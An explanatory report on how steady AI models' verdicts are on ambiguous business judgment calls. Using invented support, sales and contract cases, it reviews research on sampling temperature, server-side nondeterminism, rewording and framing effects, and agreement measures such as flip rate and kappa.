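# How steady are AI models' judgments on ambiguous business decisions?

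## What is a model being asked when it is given a business judgment call?

A large language model is a program that produces text one word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies use such models for drafting and, increasingly, for small decisions. A support team asks whether a complaint should go to a manager, a sales team asks how promising an enquiry is, and a purchasing team asks how much risk a contract carries. The model's answer contains a verdict (the decision, score or price) and usually a rationale (the reasons it gives for the verdict). Steadiness here means whether the same case gets the same verdict when someone asks again, words the question differently, or uses a newer version of the model.

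### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, and later sections return to them.

A customer of a software company writes to support for the third time in two weeks that her monthly invoice export fails. She has a workaround. Her firm pays $900 a month, and its subscription is up for renewal in seven weeks. She ends her message by saying she has started looking at alternatives. The team lead pastes the ticket into a model and asks whether to escalate it to the support manager today.

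A salesperson has time for one call this afternoon. Lead A is a 40-person firm that asked for a quote yesterday and would bring in about $8,000 a year. Lead B is a 2,000-person firm where someone attended a webinar and downloaded a brochure. If Lead B bought, it would bring in about $120,000 a year. The salesperson asks the model what each lead is worth and which one to call.

A manufacturer buys components for $400,000 a year under a supply contract that caps the supplier's liability "for any claim" at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. The manufacturer could recover up to $1.2 million for three failed deliveries if the cap applies to each claim separately, but at most $400,000 if it applies to all claims together. The manufacturer asks the model to rate its exposure as low, medium or high.

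How many times the customer has written is a factual question that anyone can answer by checking the ticket. Whether to escalate is a judgment call, because two competent managers can agree on the facts and still differ on how much the third complaint weighs against the workaround. The line between the two kinds of question is not always clear. The value of a lead is partly a forecast, which sales records may later confirm, and a court could one day settle what the cap means, but neither check is available when someone has to decide.

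Each prompt also leaves out things that a manager at the company would know. The ticket does not include what an hour of the support manager's time costs, how much effort the company makes to keep a $900 account, or whether its policy is to escalate every third complaint. The sales prompt does not give either lead's chance of buying. On expected revenue alone, Lead B is the better one to call if its chance is more than one-fifteenth of Lead A's (8,000 divided by 120,000). The prompt also omits whether the company needs cash this quarter or can wait a year for a large client. The contract prompt leaves out the governing law, the size of a plausible loss, and the manufacturer's insurance and willingness to take risks.

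In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips, describing products) and checked how often models met a requirement that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, the models met it more than 98% of the time. That share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, as escalation rules tend to. Results for a requirement also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when it was unstated. These were writing tasks on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages do not carry over to decisions, but the mechanism very likely does. When a prompt leaves out company policy, the model falls back on some default, which need not match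 what the company wants.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. According to Mistral AI's documentation, the model first gives each token a raw score, and the softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. The software divides each raw score z by the temperature T before the conversion, so a token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T).

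Suppose the model, at a temperature of 1, gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 on the support ticket, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which raises the probability of "yes" to 0.69. At a temperature of 0.2 it is 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. A guide from the University of New Mexico argues that the real lesson of temperature is about variance, though people often describe the setting as a control for creativity.

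*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) describes one answer as a single draw from a distribution. Many models write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, and a chance difference in an early word can lead to a different conclusion. The verdict probability is the share of repeated runs that return a given verdict when the model and prompt are fixed. The practical way to estimate it is to run the prompt many times and count the verdicts. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the true value is 0.6.

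The ticket at 0.6 is a close case, meaning that the model leans only slightly toward one verdict. Verdicts should change mostly on close cases, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern in Jev, a model built to return decisions with probabilities attached. Jev judged whether chemistry answers met the items of a grading rubric. Over five passes, 2.9% of the items changed verdict at least once, and all of them had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. Jev is not a conversational language model, so the 2.9% doesn't indicate how often a chatbot would change its verdicts.

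Lowering the temperature makes the answers to a close case more consistent, but the case is still close. The ticket would get "yes" almost every time, but if a small rewording moved the underlying probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.45, it would get "no" almost every time. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers in practice. Many users of current models also cannot set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.8. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, shows a similar error for GPT-5 mini, which accepted only the default of 1.

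### Three kinds of consistency, and accuracy

Repeat consistency is how often the same model gives the same verdict on an identical prompt. It follows from the verdict probability. If a yes-or-no question gets "yes" with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 when p is 0.9 and 0.52 when p is 0.6. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a closely related score for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their score is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum, because the score is meant to measure consistency independently of accuracy.

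Rephrasing consistency is how often prompts with the same meaning but different wording get the same verdict. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contains an example close to the two sales leads. A model judges, from an investor's viewpoint, which business model is "more likely to succeed", and a second prompt changes the phrase to "more probable to succeed" but leaves the descriptions of the businesses untouched. If a new version of the support ticket adds that the customer is a hospital, the meaning has changed, and a different verdict may be the right response. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, likewise accept different answers when a legitimate difference in context justifies them, but otherwise expect answers to stay the same. Their formal definition requires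 equivalent prompts to yield answers with the same expected amount of information. That test is too weak for business decisions, because "call Lead A" and "call Lead B" can be equally informative. Comparing the verdicts themselves avoids this problem.

Version drift is a change in verdicts on the same cases and prompts after the model is updated or replaced. A new default setting can cause it. For example, the effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that a request that leaves this setting blank now runs at medium effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran it at high. A company that leaves the setting blank and changes only the model's name in its code therefore also lowers the effort.

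A model can do well on all three and still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked several models 30 questions about confidentiality agreements. The models had to say whether the contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it, and each question had a fixed answer. Given the identical request twelve times, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label every time on all 30 questions, but that label was wrong on five of them. In a separate run with four different layouts of the request, GPT-6 Astra gave the same label in every layout on 28 of the 30 questions, but was wrong on six of those. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on only 25 questions, but was wrong on just one of them. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models, but these results show that a steadier model is not necessarily more accurate.

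A judgment call has no answer key. The nearest substitute is the company's own policy, or the view of people it trusts to apply that policy, though experts also disagree with one another. A model could be consistent and still go against the company's policy, for example by sending every billing complaint to the manager when the company wants the manager to see none of them.

### Flip rate and kappa

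The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes between two conditions: two runs, two wordings or two model versions. Suppose the support team runs two wordings of its escalation question on 100 tickets, with these results:

| | Wording 2: escalate | Wording 2: do not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording 1: escalate** | 10 | 5 |
| **Wording 1: do not escalate** | 5 | 80 |

The wordings agree on 90 of the 100 tickets, so raw agreement is 90% and the flip rate is 10%. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most tickets are routine and each wording escalates only 15 in 100. If each wording escalated at random at that rate, both would escalate 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both would decline 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, so they would agree 74.5% of the time.

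Kappa corrects for this. The formula, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, use as their main measure of agreement, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If 45 tickets had been escalated under both wordings and 45 under neither, with the same ten flips, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The flip rate is 10% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human annotators on 1,994 items, but they were doing a different task, so the figure is more useful as a reference point than as a passing threshold.

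In the table, the model escalated 20 tickets under at least one wording, and for half of those its decision changed with the wording. Yet it escalated 15 tickets in total under each wording, so a team looking only at weekly escalation counts would see no change. Accuracy scores can also stay the same when individual answers change. When Zhang and colleagues changed which other questions a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, could see beside the one it had to answer, nine of its 90 answers changed and its score stayed at 68 correct.

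### What LLM judges can show about business scoring

Much of the research on how steady models' verdicts are concerns LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts. A judge might rate a chatbot's reply for completeness or pick the better of two essays. As in the three invented cases, the model reads a text, applies loose criteria, and gives a short verdict. Companies also use these scores directly, and Lau lists routing customer queries and triaging complaints among the uses.

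In her own test, models released in 2024 and 2025 scored each answer from a real company chatbot ten times. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a few answers full marks for accuracy in some runs and zero in others. Both Claude models scored one answer near zero because it described business tools, while they interpreted the question as being about what the assistant itself could do. The GPT and Gemini models rated the same answer highly. The models had resolved an ambiguity differently, as two lawyers might with the contract's cap, and none had misread a fact.

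Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, and their results suggest that questions of preference are harder to agree on than questions with a checkable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 against the labels on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 0.489 on MT-Bench, where the labels record what experts preferred. Some of the gap may come from MT-Bench allowing ties, which gives a judge another way to disagree with the labels. They also found that some judges were both reproducible and biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, a measure of agreement with itself, but its choices were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, even though it saw every pair in both orders. A salesperson who always pasted Lead A first could therefore get a steady answer that was partly due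 to the order.

The analogy is weakest on consequences. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a judge's reliability into four parts: valid judgments, resistance to bias, errors that are independent of other judges' errors, and a procedure that others can audit. None of these covers the consequences of a wrong verdict, which for the ticket are a lost account or a wasted hour, depending on the error. A judge comparing two essays also has nearly all the information it needs, whereas the ticket prompt leaves out the support manager's policy and budget. Judge studies are therefore better evidence that verdicts change, and of what changes them, than of how often a particular company's decisions will change.

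## Why can the identical question get a different verdict?

If the team lead gives the same model the same support ticket and question twice, the verdicts can differ for two reasons. The software picks words partly at random, and the servers may round their arithmetic differently from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random word choice but not the rounding differences.

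### How one early word can change the verdict

Each token the software picks becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities, so a chance pick can affect everything after it. Only one pick matters if the answer is a bare "yes" or "no", but hundreds may matter if the rationale comes first.

Suppose the model opens its rationale for the ticket with the coming renewal in 70% of runs and with the workaround in the other 30% (all the probabilities in this example are invented). After opening with the renewal, it tends to discuss losing the account next, and it recommends escalation 75% of the time, compared with 25% after opening with the workaround. The overall probability of "escalate" is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, the figure used for this ticket earlier. Both rationales would cite true facts from the ticket, and each would fit its own verdict.

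At a very low temperature, both picks would be the more likely option. But if the two openings were almost equally likely, a tiny disturbance would be enough to change which one the model picks.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

That disturbance comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

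The order of addition changes with how many requests the server is handling, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the last digits of the token scores. The Lab points out that the same batch gives the same result every time, which counts against engineers' frequent explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Customers can't see or control who else is using the service, so the variation looks random to them.

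At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so a change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost tied. The Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this split did no harm, but a split between the renewal and the workaround might.

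The Lab then swapped in routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds the fix into SGLang, a program for running models on servers. The server operator has to install such a fix, so a company that buys access to a hosted model can't do it alone.

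Longer answers are more likely to change between runs. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching, a 10-token answer would stay the same 99% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this problem in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Small rounding differences in early tokens led to different chains of reasoning and affected accuracy.

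A different text need not mean a different answer, so the two need separate counts. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. These are some of their results for GPT-4o, with a few example questions in each prompt:

| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
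|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Public relations | 92.7% | 37.3% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15% between its best and worst runs. Models were less stable when they wrote longer answers. In this version of the test, they were also more stable on tasks where they were more accurate. When the team ran Llama-3-8B on its own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the results were identical every time, which fits the batching explanation. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and every question had a right answer, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current model's escalation decisions.

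Newer models that carry out long tasks still give varying results at temperature zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks passed in one run and failed in another with the same coding model, as did 104 of 820 with GLM-5. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation in success rates between runs and sometimes increased it.

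Models are much steadier on other tasks. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), which deals with questions about the contents of documents, the wording of repeated answers at temperature zero differed 1% to 7% of the time, but more than 99% of the answers were equivalent. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested something closer to a judgment call by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decide 100 contested content-moderation cases 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.1. The model approved the same 84 cases and removed the same 16 every time, although its reasoning was unstable in half of the cases, so a case that looks contestable is apparently not always a close one for the model.

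### Scores for a company chatbot

Lau used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge a company chatbot's answers. Each model scored every question-and-answer pair from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

Completeness scores varied most. The prompt asked whether the answer was "a complete response" but did not define one, so each model had to apply its own standard. In one pair, the chatbot explained that it could not provide a diagram the user wanted. Gemini scored the reply 1 because it fully explained the limitation, while GPT-4o scored it 0.5 because the reply offered no alternatives. Either standard is reasonable, and a model that switches between such standards will give different scores from run to run.

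Setting the temperature to zero reduced variation much more for some models than for others. It eliminated or nearly eliminated the variation in Gemini's scores and clearly reduced it for the two GPT models. It barely helped the Claude models, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at zero than at 1. Lau suggests that differences in the models' design or in how they pick words may be responsible. The prompt also asked for the reasoning before each score, so a small early difference could grow before the model gave its score. The study did not test either explanation.

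The material is closer to real business use than a school-style multiple-choice test. However, the question set appears to be small, though Lau gives no count, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test because its data are private.

### Steady answers that are wrong

In a much larger test, *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in nine marketing and management journals was true or false. They ran the identical prompt ten times per hypothesis, on GPT-3.5 in 2024 and on GPT-5 mini in 2025, and compared the answers with the published findings.

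| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all ten runs | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Right in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong in all ten runs | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* can make GPT-5 mini look less consistent than it was. The release illustrates the inconsistency with a figure of 73%, which is the share of hypotheses the model got right all ten times. The model also got 13.9% wrong all ten times, so it was consistent on 86.8%.

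About one in six of the steady answers was therefore wrong, in both years. The errors were heavily one-sided, with the model usually calling a hypothesis true even when the research had not supported it. In the table, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall but only 16.4% of the time on unsupported hypotheses, so these can make up at most about 24% of the sample. A program that answered "true" to everything would then be perfectly consistent and right at least 76% of the time, at most four points below GPT-5 mini.

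A sales team could have the same problem with a model that calls every lead promising. The model would give the same answer every time the team repeated the question, so repeating it would not reveal that the model was failing to separate good leads from bad ones.

Cicek told the university that answers on several hypotheses had split five to five between true and false. However, the models were guessing research results, which is different from deciding what a company should do. The team also notes that a published finding can be wrong. GPT-3.5 was already old when they tested it, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of a model that newer ones have since replaced.

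### Why an average hides the close cases

Suppose a model judges 100 support tickets, of which 90 are clear and 10 are close cases. It returns its usual verdict in 99% of runs on the clear tickets, but in only 55% of runs on the close ones. The average is (90 × 99 + 10 × 55) / 100, or about 95%, which makes the model look steady despite the close cases. The table shows this average and two other measures of the same tickets.

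| | 90 clear tickets | 10 close tickets | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with the usual verdict | 99.0% | 55.0% | 94.6% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 98.0% | 50.5% | 93.3% |
| Chance that ten runs all agree | 90.4% | 0.3% | 81.4% |

If the team ran every ticket twice, it could expect about seven to change verdict, and five of those would come from the ten close ones. A close ticket is therefore almost as likely to change verdict on a second run as to keep it. The team is also most likely to want advice on the close tickets, since it could probably have handled many of the clear ones without a model.

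The right-hand column shows 95%, 93% and 81% for the same model on the same tickets. Consistency figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies measure consistency the same way. For example, Cicek and colleagues' 86.8% required ten matching answers, so it would have been higher if they had compared only two runs at a time.

Real data also show changes concentrated in a small share of comparisons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four LLM judges compare answers from ten models with a reference answer, running each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. On the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These figures suggest that the changes came from roughly 12% of the comparisons (4.9% divided by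 40%), and that a typical one of these split about 7 to 3 or 8 to 2 across its ten runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's top three and top five still contained the same models in all ten runs, because hundreds of small changes in both directions largely cancelled out. That is good enough for someone who only wants to know which models are best, but the verdict on an individual customer's ticket could still change from one run to the next.

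The four judges also varied greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the test. Ayyagari used a single cloud platform and did not rule out that the platform sometimes reused stored answers, which would make the judges look steadier than they are.

In *ListQA* (2026), a judge model scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Each model's average score moved by less than 0.002 between runs, but 10% to 14% of the individual answers did not get the same score all five times.

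### Repeat runs on models from 2026

The evidence from newer models comes mostly from questions with fixed answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems the same questions five times between March and May 2026. They used both the ordinary chat window and the API, which lets a company's own software call a model. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat window. The figures were 96.5% and 90.9% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and 98.4% and 97.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

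Part of the gap probably comes from the hidden instructions that chat products add to every conversation. When the researchers added approximate copies of these instructions to their API requests, agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%. So a team lead who pastes tickets into a chat window may get less steady verdicts than a developer's API test would suggest. The measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The researchers also could not confirm that the chat window and the API always ran exactly the same model.

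Newer models are not always steadier. Norman and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with themselves on MT-Bench, the test based on expert preferences, using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.946, slightly below the older Sonnet 4 at 0.960. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977, Claude Opus 4.6 0.958, GPT-5.4 0.932 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.889. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored highest at 0.992.

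*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found even larger differences between models. Fourteen models each answered 294 questions twice, and 5.37% of the results changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, or about 11% of its results. With only two runs, a temporary service fault during one run could have inflated the count.

Grading against a rubric is closer to a judgment call than answering a factual question is. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the LLM judge Luna graded 82 answer-criterion pairs twice and changed its verdict on 11 (13%). The sample is small, but the rate is well above the roughly 3% of results that changed between two API runs in Wang and colleagues' test.

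## Why does rewording change a verdict, and how often?

Random word choice and rounding can change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording can change it without either, because the model computes the probability of each next token from everything in the prompt. It therefore gives "yes" a different probability after "Should we escalate this ticket?" than after "Does this ticket need escalating?", though the difference may be tiny.

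Wording can matter most when the prompt doesn't say how to weigh the considerations. If the ticket prompt included a policy of escalating every third complaint, the model could apply it no matter how the team lead phrased the question. Without a policy, the model falls back on a default standard, and "need" suggests a stricter one than "should". This fits with what Yang and colleagues found, that results varied more between prompts when a requirement was unstated.

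### How far wording can push a close case

A simple formula, invented here for illustration, shows why the same change of wording can reverse one case and leave another alone:

verdict probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(lean + push))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The lean is how strongly the facts favour "yes", with zero meaning an even balance. The push is how much the wording adds to the lean or takes away from it.

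| Lean of the case | Push of −0.8 | No push | Push of +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (close) | 35% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 (fairly clear) | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| 4 (clear) | 96% | 98% | 99% |

The two wordings differ by 38 percentage points on the close case and by 3 on the clear one. The more likely verdict changes only on the close case, where the push is larger than the lean. The support ticket has a 0.6 probability of "yes", which is a lean of about 0.4, so a push more negative than −0.4 would make "no" its usual verdict. Real models are less regular than this, because the same phrase may push one ticket toward "yes" and another toward "no", and its effect may change with the model version.

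Temperature affects how the change appears. Near zero, each wording almost always gets its more likely verdict, so a team that repeated either one would see almost perfect consistency. At a temperature of 1, two runs with different wordings would disagree 57% of the time, but two runs with the same wording would disagree about 43% of the time. Rewording adds the other 14 points, which is the square of the difference between the two verdict probabilities. Researchers who never repeat an identical prompt would attribute all 57 points to the wording.

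### When the new wording shifts the emphasis

Rewording changes the words but leaves the question the same, as when a team lead asks whether to "pass the ticket to the support manager" instead of whether to "escalate" it. Reframing keeps the facts but shifts the emphasis. The team lead might ask "Can this ticket wait until tomorrow?" or "This should go to the manager, shouldn't it?", or mention a 30% chance of losing the customer instead of a 70% chance of keeping her. People react to reframing too, so it is less surprising when a model does, but the company's reasons for escalating have not changed.

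*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reframing on 240 invented decisions about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each decision was presented with four different chances of turning out well (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%). At each level, a "gain" version of the prompt gave the chance of the good outcome, a "loss" version gave the chance of not getting it, and a third version was neutral, making 2,880 prompts in total. Seven models, run at a temperature of zero, had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

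The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of comparisons, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. In nearly all the other changes, the recommendation was less favorable to acting under the loss version. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from uncertain under the gain version to no under the loss version, and another 681 were from yes to uncertain. GPT-4o mini's recommendations changed most often, in 63.3% of comparisons. Those of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed in about 23%.

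Random variation between runs explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times. Runs of the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while runs of the gain and loss versions disagreed with each other 34.3% of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between the versions fell to 6.7%, about the same as between runs of a single version. Telling the models to work out both probabilities reduced it only to 22.8%. Much of the effect apparently came from which of the two probabilities the prompt stated.

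These scenarios are closer to real business decisions than most tests are, though they are synthetic and short. Outright reversals may also be rare partly because the models could answer "uncertain". A team lead who asks whether to escalate today doesn't offer that option, and the study did not measure how often verdicts would flip without it.

Leading questions and antonyms can also change a model's answers. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested several open and commercial models on yes-or-no questions reworded in four ways: with synonyms, with antonyms, with phrases that invite agreement, and with stronger versions of those phrases. Many models became more likely to answer "yes" when the question invited agreement, and the models were particularly prone to inconsistent answers when a question used an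 antonym. An antonym calls for the opposite answer, so a model that answers "yes" to both "Is this ticket urgent?" and "Can this ticket wait?" has contradicted itself. Some of these tendencies were present before the later training that teaches models to act as assistants, and that training did not fully remove them.

Many studies of paraphrase mix rewording with some reframing. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work culture and education, each with five paraphrases. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at a temperature of zero. One question, whether higher education should be provided at no cost to students, was paraphrased as whether governments should eliminate tuition fees and whether students should have the right to attend without paying. The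 last version changes the question, because someone could reasonably want free university and still doubt that it is a right.

For the three steadiest models, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of answers matched the model's own majority answer to that question. This measure makes the models look steadier than they are, because if a model answers only "yes" or "no", at least three of its five answers to a question must match the majority, and it can't score below 60%. A score of 90% means one dissenting answer for every two questions, on average. Agreement between answers to the original question and answers to its paraphrases, corrected for chance (kappa), was between 0.64 and 0.67 for these three models, but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All five models are old by now, and only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases.

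### Five wordings of the same instruction

A larger study, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), tried harder to keep the meaning fixed. The team, at the freelancing company Upwork, took instructions that researchers use for LLM judges and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, which people then reviewed. For example, "Is the response understandable?" was reworded to ask whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". The team paired 12 datasets with six families of judging instructions wherever the two fitted, which gave 33 combinations. They tested each combination in five wordings (the original and four paraphrases) on GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B, which made 825 conditions, all at a temperature close to zero.

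Their main measure is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. The team treated the five wordings as if they were five people judging the same texts. As a baseline, they ran identical prompts five times on 100 samples per model and got a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged about 0.40.

| What the models judged | Kappa across five wordings |
|---|---|
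| Whether an answer follows from the evidence | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is specific | 0.39 |
| Whether two texts have the same content | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.31 |
| How good an open-ended answer is, from 1 to 10 | 0.28 |
| Whether a reply is of good quality | 0.26 |

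Verdicts were steadiest on criteria that the model could check against evidence or a reference answer. They were least steady on whether a reply is "good", which is closer to deciding whether a complaint is serious enough to escalate. These results are averages across models, which differed widely. On correctness, GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 and Qwen3-VL only 0.20.

Two other figures in the paper make the size of the effect less certain. Subasic and colleagues give the kappa across wordings as 0.24 in their text but 0.40 in their detailed results, and do not explain the gap. They also found that at a temperature of 0.7, agreement between repeat runs of the identical prompt was only 0.39. That is as low as the agreement between different wordings at a temperature near zero, so a company using a higher temperature might see this much variation without rewording anything. It is also surprisingly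 low compared with the repeat runs in *ListQA* at the same temperature, although the *ListQA* figures do not correct for chance.

The wordings averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but pairs with higher scores did not produce more similar verdicts (the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant). No single wording was best on every dataset. Checking that a new version of the escalation question keeps the same meaning is therefore unlikely to show whether it will change verdicts. A later section examines one possible remedy, which is to ask the question in several wordings and combine the answers.

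#### The same wordings given to people

People's verdicts were more consistent than the models' when the instructions were reworded. The team hired ten experienced freelancers to judge 650 items using the same sets of paraphrased instructions. At least three people rated each item, and nobody saw an item twice in a row with different instructions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, twice the models' average. The comparison should have favoured the models, because the human figure includes disagreement between different people, while each model was compared only with itself.

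The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. The team says it normalised its human figures to a range of 0 to 1, but kappa can fall below zero. If the team rescaled them from a range of −1 to 1, the human result would be an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the lead over the models would halve. Rewording affects people too. In earlier research that the team cites, paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

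The paraphrased instructions were not fully equivalent. Three annotators rated how closely each pair asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable responses to a slightly different question. But the freelancers worked from the same paraphrases and still agreed fairly well, so differences in meaning probably do not account for most of the models' disagreement.

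The study provides little evidence about newer models. Subasic and colleagues argue that the problem persists in them, based on a check that gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the same 400 examples and measured agreement between the two. Kappa was 0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summaries. Two models can disagree about summaries even if neither changes its verdict when the wording changes, so the check doesn't show how steady GPT-5.1 is.

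### Separating rewording from repetition

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 LLM judges, including many newer models, on 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. Each judge saw every item under two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also received identical prompts more than once. The effect of rewording is how much less a judge agreed with itself across the two wordings than on identical prompts. All but one of the judges ran at a temperature of zero.

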